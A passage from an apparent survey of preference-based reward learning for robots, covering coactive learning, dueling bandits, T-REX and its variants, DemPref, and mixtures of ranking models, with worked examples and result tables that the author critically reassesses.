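This is a version of the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms. Suppose the robot proposes the quick handover, with features (2, 0), and the person clicks the high one, with features (1, 2). The new weights are (−1, 2), which give the quick, high and slow handovers scores of −2, 3 and 2. The slow handover now also outscores the quick one, although the person gave no feedback on it. If the person likes the slow handover best and clicks it next, the weights become (−2, 1) and it ranks first.

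Each click supplies only one pair, in which the clicked motion is preferred to the proposed one. Clicking the third motion also implies that the second was no better than the first, but the update ignores this. The program therefore uses less of the information in each click than a full pairwise reduction would, and it avoids counting overlapping pairs as separate evidence.

### How many corrections people needed

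Five people not involved in the research each trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks, giving feedback until they were satisfied with the top motion. On average, they made about three re-rankings and two arm corrections per task and spent 5.5 minutes on each. They then rated their own and each other's results from 1 to 5.

| User | Re-rankings per task | Arm corrections per task | Minutes per task | Rating of own motions | Rating of others' motions |
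|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6 between the two ratings and conclude that preferences varied slightly between users. That figure ignores the direction of the difference, and users 1 and 4 preferred other people's motions to their own. When direction is counted, people rated their own motions only 0.24 higher on average. The two people who trained the PR2 rated their own motions 3.5 and 4.1, and each other's 3.6 and 4.1. So people could quickly get motions they found acceptable, but there is little evidence that the robot learned anyone's personal taste.

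People mostly re-ranked on easy tasks and relied more on arm corrections as the tasks got harder. Jain and colleagues suggest that people re-ranked more often because it was easier. That may be so, but people could also have started with re-ranking to find a reasonable motion and then fixed the details by hand.

A larger test used motions that experts had rated from 1 to 5: 1,300 from the checkout and 2,100 from the household. The program never saw these ratings. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, the rating of its top motion was 89% of the best available rating at the checkout and 85% in the household. A planner with hand-written preferences, such as keeping a flower vase upright, reached 57% and 44%. With new objects and surroundings, a robot that had trained on other tasks started with better rankings than an untrained one, though the untrained one caught up with more feedback.

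### A guarantee that allows for mistakes

The update comes from *coactive learning*, a framework that Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proposed in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* for systems such as search engines. It assumes that the person has a true reward function $R^*$, a weighted sum with weights $\omega^*$. If $\xi_t^*$ is the best possible behaviour in round $t$, the person's choice must satisfy

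$$\mathbb{E}[R^*(\bar{\xi}_t)] - R^*(\xi_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(R^*(\xi_t^*) - R^*(\xi_t)\big) - \varepsilon_t$$

The left side is the average improvement from the person's choice, and the bracket on the right is the largest improvement available. The person's choice must achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) of that largest improvement on average, and $\varepsilon_t$ measures any shortfall.

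This allows frequent mistakes. Suppose someone cares only about speed and gives the quick, high and slow handovers rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The robot proposes the high one. The person picks the quick one 80% of the time and mistakenly picks the slow one 20% of the time. The average gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the largest possible gain is 1, so the answers satisfy the condition with $\alpha = 0.6$ and no shortfall.

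The guarantee concerns *regret*, which is how far the robot's proposals fall short of the best behaviour, averaged over $T$ rounds:

$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; \frac{2C\,\lVert\omega^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

Here $C$ is the greatest length of any behaviour's feature list. The proof compares the product $\omega^{*\top}\omega$ of the true and learned weights, which equals the sum of all the improvements from the person's choices, with the length of $\omega$, which grows no faster than $2C\sqrt{T}$. The length is limited in this way because the robot always proposes the behaviour with its highest score, so a correction never points in the same direction as its current weights. Since the product of two lists of weights cannot exceed the product of their lengths, the improvements add up to at most $2C\lVert\omega^*\rVert\sqrt{T}$. The average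 improvement per round must therefore shrink, and if people keep gaining a fixed fraction of the improvement available, the amount available must shrink too.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no coactive algorithm can guarantee a faster rate than $1/\sqrt{T}$ in general. But the upper bound on regret is too loose to explain why about five corrections were enough. With the three handovers and $\alpha = 0.6$, it stays above 2, the largest regret these handovers allow, for the first 13 rounds.

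Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the assumption about people using data from 16 students who answered questions with Google. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list and asked five assessors to judge relevance. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The clicks were reliable even when the researchers reversed Google's top ten. This supports the assumption for web search, where people click on what they want anyway. The evidence for arm motions is less direct, and comes from users rating the learned motions higher as they gave more feedback.

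Assuming that people's corrections are perfect can lead a program to choose worse motions. Jain and colleagues compared their program with one that treated every correction as the best possible motion. That program collected contradictory examples, and at the checkout its top motion reached 45% of the best rating, compared with 89% for theirs. The two programs also update their weights differently, so the assumption may not account for the whole gap.

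The Bradley-Terry model requires a stronger assumption than coactive learning does, because its probabilities must be right for every pair of behaviours, even two near the bottom of the list. Coactive learning's condition does not cover those pairs, so a person can satisfy it even if they muddle the bottom of the list or never look at it. Both approaches assume one fixed reward function.

Coactive learning gains this freedom but gives the robot no measure of its own uncertainty, so the robot cannot work out which question would have the highest information gain and relies on the person to decide when to stop. The condition is also hard to refute, because some combination of $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon_t$ fits any set of answers. If someone keeps making the same mistake, the second term in the bound does not shrink, and the guarantee may be very weak.

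Fitting Bradley-Terry to the recorded clicks alone would make the robot's proposals look worse than they are, because a pair enters the data only when the proposal loses. A fair fit would also have to include the rounds in which the person accepted the proposal.

### Modelling an expert who makes mistakes

Akrour and colleagues developed a related method between 2011 and 2014, and eventually modelled mistakes explicitly. They wanted to train swarms of robots, where an expert can recognise good group behaviour but cannot write a reward function for each robot. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), the expert ranks each new behaviour against all the earlier ones. The program then breaks the ranking into pairs and, without using probabilities, looks for weights that satisfy every pair by a margin, with a penalty for each violation. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer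 and Sebag, 2012) reduced the expert's work to one comparison per round, between the new behaviour and the best so far. With simulated experts, it took about 15 comparisons to match a method that had started from an expert's demonstration.

*Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) points out that the 2012 method ignored errors in the expert's judgments, and proposes a model in which mistakes happen only when two behaviours are close in value. If $z$ is the difference in reward between A and B, the probability of preferring A is

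$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\delta} \quad \text{for } |z| < \delta$$

The model assumes that the expert is always right when the difference exceeds the threshold $\delta$, whereas Bradley-Terry allows for a mistake however large the difference. With a fixed threshold, one large mistake could permanently rule out the correct weights, so the program lets $\delta$ vary from one answer to the next, between 0 and a maximum $M$, and averages over the possible values. With $M = 1$ and a difference of 0.5, the expert gives the right answer 92% of the time under this model.

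*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) tested the model with simulated users and found that they made more mistakes when the program underestimated their competence. The program gave less weight to their answers and learned more slowly, so it kept showing them poor behaviours that were hard to tell apart. The users were simulated with the same kind of error model, so the result shows how such a cycle could arise but not how often it happens with people. The paper also reports that Nao, a small humanoid robot, learned to reach a target pose, such as raising a hand, after 10 comparisons in a task with 13 states and after 24 comparisons in a task with 20 states.

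### Building a ranking from duels

In coactive learning the person finds the better option, whereas in a *dueling bandit* the program chooses both options and the person only picks between them. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who has to find the best slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", while still playing. Schneider and Kummert (2017), in *Exploring Embodiment and Dueling Bandit Learning for Preference Adaptation in Human-Robot Interaction*, used duels to learn which kinds of exercise people preferred. Their method starts with pairs and ends with a ranking, the reverse of a pairwise reduction.

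The 53 participants came from a university campus. The researchers assigned 18 of them to a computer screen alone, 18 to a screen that also showed a virtual Nao, and 17 to a screen with a real Nao standing beside it. The exercises fell into five categories: strength, cardio, endurance, stretching and relaxation. In each duel, the program chose two categories and randomly picked one of the six exercises in each. It showed the two names as text, and the participant selected the exercise they preferred. After 20 duels, which took about 10 minutes, the program ranked the categories by how many others each had beaten.

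The program chose its duels with an algorithm from Wu and Liu's (2016) *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*. For each pair of categories, the algorithm counts the wins on both sides and keeps a probability distribution for how often the person prefers one to the other. It draws a random value from each distribution and selects the category that beats the most others in that draw, leaving out any unlikely to be the best. It then draws again to find the strongest opponent among the pairs still uncertain. Schneider and Kummert left out the part of the algorithm that exploits what it has learned, because they wanted only new information.

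This algorithm looks for a *Copeland winner*, the option that beats the most others. At least one always exists, even if preferences form a cycle, so the options don't need a consistent order. An option that beats every other one is a special case. However, Wu and Liu's performance guarantee assumes that no pair is exactly even, as the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) notes.

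Allowing for cycles makes sense here because drawing exercises at random can create them even when the person is perfectly consistent. Suppose someone scores three stretching exercises 2, 4 and 9, three cardio exercises 1, 6 and 8, and three strength exercises 3, 5 and 7, and always picks the exercise with the higher score. Stretching then beats cardio, cardio beats strength, and strength beats stretching, each in five of the nine possible duels.

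The final ranking has to put the five categories in order even if the preferences between them contain a cycle. If the preferences are transitive, the categories have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and sorting them by wins gives the right order. If there is a cycle, at least two categories have the same number of wins, and their order in the list is arbitrary. Twenty duels over ten pairs also give only about two answers per pair, too few to tell a real cycle from a few careless choices.

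Learning each pair separately requires many more comparisons as the number of options grows. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) notes that the general guarantee for this algorithm worsens with the square of the number of options, which may make it practical only for small sets. Wang, Sun and Li write in *Preference is More than Comparisons* that existing remedies for sparse feedback rely heavily on reward models with rigid assumptions. Jain and colleagues made one such assumption, the weighted sum, which let their robot rank motions that nobody had compared.

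Schneider and Kummert used a simulation to compare their learned rankings with random ones. One measure counted how many of the five categories the program wrongly placed above the person's favourite, which averages two for a random order. The other measure covered the whole list and gave more weight to errors near the top. The learned rankings did significantly better on both (p < 0.001), but a random order is easy to beat. Participants also gave their own order only if they were dissatisfied with the program's, so anyone who accepted the program's ranking would seem to count as agreeing with it completely, even if they would have written a different one. Having everyone sort the five categories before seeing the program's ranking would have been a harder test.

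The researchers expected people to rate a real robot more highly than a virtual one, but found no significant difference. People liked both robots more than the screen alone, but did not consider them more intelligent. Ranking errors and satisfaction with the rankings did not differ significantly between the three groups either. With 17 or 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The robots also only read out the text on the screen, and neither performed the exercises that people were choosing between.

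## Ranking demonstrations to do better than the demonstrator

The studies of arm motions and exercises needed new feedback in every round, but the T-REX method needs a ranking only at the start. Brown, Goo and colleagues designed it for tasks that nobody can demonstrate well, but for which someone can tell poor attempts from very poor ones (*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, 2019).

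The program first fits a reward function to the ranked demonstrations. It then trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing the robot's next action, by trial and error on that reward. The reward function is a neural network that gives every moment $s$ of a demonstration a number, and the demonstration's reward is the total:

$$R(\xi) = \sum_{s \in \xi} r(s)$$

These totals go into the pairwise loss. The network learns its own features from joint readings or screen images, so nobody has to choose them.

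### One judgment, many clips

A large network needs more examples than a short ranking provides, so T-REX cuts the demonstrations into clips. For each training example, it picks two demonstrations, cuts a clip of the same length from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. In one simulated running task, it drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips from nine demonstrations of 1,000 steps. Nine demonstrations form 36 pairs, so each pair of demonstrations supplied about 139 labels on average.

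This also assumes that every clip has the same rank as the demonstration it came from. That is reasonable for running, where one stretch looks much like another, but less so for handovers. A good handover may begin with a hesitation, and in a bad one the robot may move smoothly until it stops too close to the person's face, so clips from the start of each would get the wrong label.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the clip labels are noisy. In most of their video games, they required the clip from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. This worked better than random clips, but it favours rewards that rise as the game goes on. In the driving game Enduro, policies trained on short clips scored no points, so the researchers used nearly complete demonstrations. A robot that asks people to rank complete behaviours, and fits its reward to them, doesn't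 need to assume that a clip from a better demonstration is itself better.

### Why a ranking can point past the best demonstration

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations. Older methods usually choose a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so if the demonstrator is poor, the resulting policy is poor too. T-REX instead learns a reward that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher total reward.

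Suppose three demonstrated handovers take 8, 6 and 4 seconds, and the person prefers the faster ones. A reward that rises with speed fits this ranking and also scores a 3-second handover above all three, although nobody demonstrated one. But it scores a half-second handover even higher, which the person might find frightening. The ranking doesn't show at what speed the person would stop preferring faster handovers.

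Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out a condition that guarantees improvement. It applies to a weighted sum of features in which the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ at any moment, the new policy beats the average demonstration whenever

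$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J^*$ is the true reward of the best possible policy, and $J_D$ is the average true reward of the demonstrations. $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the best policy and the learned one in the expected total of any feature. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later moments count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per moment adds 2 to the right side. The demonstrator must therefore fall short of the best policy by more than the total on the right side. The error also has to be small everywhere, including in situations that no demonstration reached, which nobody can check without knowing the true reward.

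The same paper argues that pairs narrow down the possible rewards quickly. If each new pair rules out half of the remaining wrong weights, seven pairs rule out more than 99% of the wrong weights. Pairs from a single ranking are less efficient because many rule out nothing new. A ranking of twelve demonstrations has 66 pairs, but if it contains no mistakes, the 11 pairs of neighbours imply all the others.

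### Results with rankings from the true score

In the main T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked demonstrations from a partly trained program by their true scores, without using human rankings. The learner never saw those scores. The table shows how far three simulated robots travelled: a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Trained on the true reward |
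|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| Half-cheetah | Worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | Worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | Worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | Worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | Worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The hopper travelled almost as far as a policy trained on the true reward, even when its best demonstration covered a quarter of that distance. In the second test, the ant did much worse than its best demonstration. Brown and colleagues attribute this to a learned reward that tracked the true one less closely.

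T-REX also beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari video games, using twelve demonstrations for each game. In Q\*bert, it scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained this trick, and the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, so the high score is weak evidence that T-REX learned the right reward from the rankings.

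Another test used recordings of novices playing five games, but the recordings were still ranked by true score rather than by people. The policy beat the best player in three games but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman, which involve mazes and several competing goals.

### When the reward points the wrong way

A reward can rank unseen demonstrations correctly and still produce a bad policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of motions, the same number of pairs as in a ranking of 324 motions.

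| Task | Unseen pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore rose as the spoon moved towards the mouth, and kept rising beyond it. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. This policy scored 277 on the learned reward, compared with 124 for a policy that fed the person properly.

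More comparisons of ordinary feeding motions would not correct this mistake, because few of them would show a spoon behind the head. A person who saw the robot's new motion could reject it at once. Jain and colleagues' method includes this check in every round, whereas T-REX trains its policy without further human feedback.

Later work has tried to add other checks. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) calculates bounds on how well a policy is likely to perform. These may expose a policy that exploits errors in the reward, but they are reliable only if the preferences are accurate and other conditions hold. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps correcting the reward as the policy reaches new situations. Its method needs no ranking, because it estimates each demonstrator's skill from the differences between demonstrators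 and asks an expert only a few questions.

### Rankings without a ranker

Brown, Goo and Niekum considered ranking tedious and error-prone, so their method, D-REX, produces its own rankings. It first uses *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each situation. It then runs the policy many times at different noise levels. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, the policy takes a random action a quarter of the time. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, counts runs with equal noise as ties, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

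D-REX works if its copy of the demonstrator is clearly better than random behaviour and gets worse as the noise increases. Brown and colleagues found that average performance fell almost steadily with noise in their tasks. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. From a single half-cheetah demonstration that scored 188, it learned a policy that scored 973. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

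The method still relied on some human judgment. For the Atari games, the researchers added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these recordings, the program sometimes stayed on the start screen and collected a small reward at every step.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that these rankings record the order of the runs but not the distances between them. Suppose three runs have rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, from best to worst. If the outer two are fixed, $r_2$ affects only two terms of the pairwise loss:

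$$-\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-\log\sigma(r_2-r_3)$$

This sum is smallest when $r_2$ lies halfway between the others. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% would therefore give the same rewards as 0%, 50% and 100%, even though a run with 1% noise should be nearly as good as one with none.

The proof lets each behaviour's reward take any value, but a reward computed from features usually can't be set independently for each behaviour. The proof also assumes that the order never changes. A person who ranks the same behaviours repeatedly may sometimes reverse two that are close in value, and the pairwise loss uses how often this happens to estimate the distance between them. Rankings by noise level contain no such reversals, so they lack the information about distance that human inconsistency can provide when the mistakes follow the model.

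Chen and colleagues' method, SSRR, replaces the ranking with numbers. It learns a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations, adds noise to the policy, and scores the noisy runs with the rough reward. It then fits an S-shaped curve of score against noise level and trains a new reward to match the curve.

SSRR's learned reward had a correlation with the true reward of 0.94 for the half-cheetah, 0.94 for the hopper and 0.97 for the ant. The original D-REX reached 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62, and D-REX with SSRR's noisy runs reached 0.86, 0.88 and 0.20. Most of the hopper's improvement therefore came from better runs, while the ant needed both the better runs and the new loss.

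Chen and colleagues also used SSRR to teach a real robot arm a topspin shot in table tennis from five demonstrations. The arm succeeded on 75% of its shots, and the successful ones returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did.

A follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), identified two weaknesses of adding noise. The damage depends on whether the noise hits an important moment, and noise produces only a limited range of bad behaviour. For example, it could make a handover shaky but would rarely produce a smooth one that ends too close to someone's face. Adding noise also cannot reveal personal taste. One person may want a fast handover and another a slow one, but both would probably dislike the shaky version.

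### Wrong pairs and human judges

Brown and colleagues tested how many ranking mistakes T-REX could tolerate, using the nine hopper demonstrations. They started with the correct order and repeatedly swapped neighbouring demonstrations, reversing one pair each time. T-REX still worked fairly well with up to about 15% of the pairs wrong, or roughly five of the 36.

These errors were mild, because swapping neighbours mostly mixes up demonstrations of similar quality and the resulting list still contains no cycles. The test plausibly simulates someone who ranks carefully and makes small mistakes, but it doesn't cover separate answers that contradict each other.

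Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of error in individual answers, including one in which each answer had a 10% chance of being reversed. They found that noisy answers led to much worse policies, even though the learned rewards still predicted unseen pairs well. One of the harmful kinds was generated with the Bradley-Terry model, so errors can do damage even when they have exactly the form the pairwise loss assumes.

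Only one T-REX experiment used human judgments, and the people in it judged pairs instead of ranking a list. Brown and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers read a short description of a game's goal, watched two of the twelve computer-generated demonstrations side by side, and chose the better one or "Not Sure". The researchers collected six answers for each pair and kept the most common one. They discarded pairs where the answers tied or "Not Sure" was most common, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

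The table compares the resulting policies with those trained on the correct ranking. The last column comes from the D-REX paper, in which Brown and colleagues trained a policy on a reward of 1 for every step, without any ranking.

| Game | Human labels that matched the score | Best demonstration | Policy from the correct ranking | Policy from human labels | Policy from a reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
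| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 221 | 253 | 69 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 587 | 0 | 0 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | not tested |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −2 | −13 | −5 |
| Q\*bert | 76% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 747 | 655 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 624 |

With human labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but in four of those five, a reward for staying in the game would have done so too. T-REX converts its learned reward to a positive number in these games, so surviving longer increases the total reward whatever the labels are. This may explain why the Beam Rider policy did as well as with the correct ranking, even though 20 of the 54 labels were wrong. In Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, T-REX scored higher with human labels than the survival reward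 did, which is better evidence that the labels taught the program something useful. In Enduro, 24 of the 58 labels were wrong and the policy scored almost nothing.

Brown and colleagues expected these labels to be less accurate than a demonstrator's own, since the workers hadn't made the demonstrations and some may have clicked at random. But combining six answers and discarding undecided pairs probably made the labels more accurate than one worker's answers. Combining the answers hides whether any one worker was consistent, and the researchers did not report whether the majority answers formed cycles.

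The workers' rankings could also be right or wrong, because each game has a score. Someone ranking handovers by personal taste has no such standard, so mistakes are harder to tell from real preferences. Later robot studies still fit personal rankings in the same way. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, for example, cites earlier work for treating a ranking as a collection of pairs. T-REX is a precedent for the training method, but it did not test whether the pairs in one person's ranking match the answers that person would give separately.

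## Ranking six motions when people disagree

T-REX needs no more human feedback once it has its ranked demonstrations. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, proposed a method called DemPref that also starts from demonstrations but then asks the person questions. The demonstration gives the robot a rough first belief about the preference weights:

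$$b_0(\omega) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\omega^\top \Phi(\xi_D)\big)$$

Here $\xi_D$ is the demonstrated motion, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be. Weights that give the demonstration a high reward start out more probable, and the person's answers then narrow the belief further.

In simulations of three tasks, the estimated weights aligned with the true ones as well after one demonstration and 10 questions as after 20 to 35 questions alone. More demonstrations did not always help. Good demonstrations were hard to produce for a simulated Fetch arm, and learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one.

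DemPref also has a version that uses rankings. The robot shows the demonstration beside two new motions, the person ranks all three, and the favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. Palan and colleagues tested ranking on simulated users, in a driving task and a moon-landing game called LunarLander. Over 25 questions, ranking three motions taught the robot as much as picking the best of five. That fits the amount of information an answer can carry, which is at most 2.6 bits for ranking three and 2.3 bits for picking from five. A real person ranking three would also have two fewer motions to watch per question.

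The 15 people in the user study, though, chose between only two motions at a time, so no real person ranked a larger set. They were teaching a real Fetch arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a longer 2021 account of DemPref, also uses only pairs in its experiments.

Each participant trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparison questions. Participants preferred the method with comparison questions but did not find it significantly easier. They also thought the robot did the task better when trained that way (p = 0.02).

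The robot trained only on demonstrations did surprisingly badly and often didn't move towards the target at all. Its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, which in one test stood closer to the robot than it had in training. The study is good evidence that choices can make up for poor demonstrations. Nobody trained the real robot with choices alone, so the study doesn't show how much the demonstrations added.

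### One robot, several reward functions

DemPref fits one reward function to one person, but several people may share a robot. Myers and colleagues describe a Fetch robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is so full that other fruit may fall off. The bottom shelf has plenty of space but holds toys. People can reasonably disagree about the best shelf, so a single reward function fitted to everyone's rankings may not suit any of them.

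Myers and colleagues instead use a *mixture* of Plackett-Luce models. They assume that there are $M$ reward functions with weights $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_M$, and that each ranking comes from one of them. If a share $\alpha_m$ of the rankings comes from reward function $m$, the probability of ranking $x$ in answer to query $Q$ is

$$P(x \mid Q) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, P(x \mid Q, \omega_m)$$

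The last factor is the ordinary Plackett-Luce probability. The robot has to learn the weights and the shares without being told who gave which ranking.

Myers and colleagues argue against fitting each person separately, even when the robot knows who is answering, because each fit would have less data and one person can have several reward functions. A driver who is usually timid, for example, may drive more aggressively when in a hurry. Outside robotics, *MoPLEx* (2026) fits the same mixture to rankings of a language model's responses, where people may rank by different criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness.

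### What pairs lose

Suppose two people share the handover robot and answer equally often. One likes speed and has weights of (1, 0), while the other dislikes it and has weights of (−1, 0). The first prefers the quick handover to the slow one 88% of the time, and the second does so 12% of the time. Their combined answers split evenly on this pair and on the other two, which is the same data one indifferent person would produce.

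Their rankings are different, as the Plackett-Luce probabilities show.

| Order | Likes speed | Dislikes speed | Both people together | One indifferent person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, high, slow | 48.6% | 2.4% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Quick, slow, high | 17.9% | 6.6% | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| High, quick, slow | 21.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| High, slow, quick | 2.9% | 21.6% | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| Slow, quick, high | 6.6% | 17.9% | 12.2% | 16.7% |
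| Slow, high, quick | 2.4% | 48.6% | 25.5% | 16.7% |

Together, the two people produce each extreme order about twice as often as any other order, whereas the indifferent person produces all six orders equally often. A single ranking is also strong evidence of who gave it. If the robot receives "quick, high, slow", the odds are 20 to 1 that it came from the person who likes speed.

A program that breaks these rankings into pairs and pools them gets the 50-50 data again. It will treat speed as irrelevant, although speed matters to both people. The program loses this information because it doesn't keep track of which pairs came from the same ranking. Requiring all the pairs in a ranking to come from the same reward function could preserve it.

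Myers and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparisons cannot identify several reward functions in general, because cases like this one exist. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that anonymous pairs are enough to recover two Bradley-Terry reward functions over at least five items, apart from special cases so rare that randomly chosen weights would never produce them. The result may start at five items because two reward functions then have 9 unknown numbers, including the share of each, and there are 10 pair probabilities to fit. With four items there are 7 unknowns and only 6 probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* notes that the result requires data on every pair.

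Two people with exactly opposite tastes who give equal shares of the answers are one of the exceptions, but cases close to an exception are difficult too. Suppose the person who likes speed gives 60% of the answers. The quick handover then beats the slow one 57.6% of the time, and the other two pairs split 54.6% to 45.4%. A single person with a slight liking for speed would produce 58.2% and 54.1% instead. Detecting such small differences would take tens of thousands of pairwise answers. A couple of hundred rankings would be enough, because the two people would give the order "slow, high, quick" 21% of the time and the single person only 13%.

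Asking the same person again can also separate a divided group from an indifferent one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare how often two answers to the same pair disagree when they come from different people and when they come from the same person. If answers count as +1 or −1, and $\tau$ is the variance between people's average answers, then

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

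Each $D$ is the probability that two answers disagree. For the quick and slow handovers, two randomly chosen answers from the divided pair of people disagree 50% of the time, but two answers from the same person disagree only 21% of the time. For indifferent people, both figures are 50%.

Asking people the same question again does not distinguish those who judge at random from those who see a tie but have to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people answer "no preference" solves this. They tested their methods only on simulated data and assumed that people answer a repeated question independently each time. People who remember their first answer would make the group look more divided than it is.

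Repeating comparisons has a further limit when everyone's tastes differ slightly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of repeats, two populations can give identical patterns of answers even though one gets more reward on average from A and the other from B. A robot that must choose one behaviour for everybody could therefore choose the wrong one, however many people it asks.

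### How many reward functions a ranking can separate

Longer rankings can separate more reward functions. Myers and colleagues show that rankings of $K$ behaviours are enough to identify a mixture, apart from rare exceptions, if the number of reward functions satisfies

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the factorial comes after the rounding. For $K=6$ the limit is $2! = 2$, so rankings of six can separate two reward functions. Rankings of eight can separate six, and rankings of ten can separate 24.

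*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proved the bound for a fixed set of at least six items. Myers and colleagues extended it to robots that choose each query from a larger collection. The proof divides the items into three non-overlapping groups. Once the reward function is fixed, the order within one group is independent of the order within the others. Any relation between these orders in the data must therefore come from the mixture, and its pattern reveals the separate reward functions.

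With six behaviours, each group contains only two. The proof therefore relies on three separate pairs, such as A against B, C against D and E against F, with all three answers coming from the same ranking. Zhang and colleagues make the same point when they explain why this method fails for anonymous pairs. A robot could in principle collect this data by asking one person about all three pairs in a row and keeping the answers together.

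The bound guarantees that mixtures within it are identifiable, but a mixture that exceeds it may be identifiable too. Zhao and colleagues also proved that rankings of four items are always enough to separate two reward functions, while rankings of three are not. Ranking six behaviours is therefore more than is needed to separate two people's reward functions, although a longer ranking still carries more information.

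By contrast, Zhao and colleagues proved that some mixtures are impossible to identify whenever $M$ is at least $(K+1)/2$, which means four or more reward functions for rankings of six. They cite an analysis of an Irish election that sorted voters into four blocs using their rankings of five candidates, and warn that a different set of blocs might have explained the same votes equally well.

### Choosing which six motions to show

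A robot with 1,000 recorded motions can form more than a quadrillion different sets of six, and many of them would teach it very little. DemPref chooses its questions by *volume removal*, which favours questions whose possible answers all seem equally likely. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that this method is seriously flawed because it gives the best possible score to showing several copies of the same motion. The robot cannot predict which copy the person will choose, but it learns nothing from the choice.

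Myers and colleagues choose the query with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(x \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(x \mid Q, \theta)\big]$$

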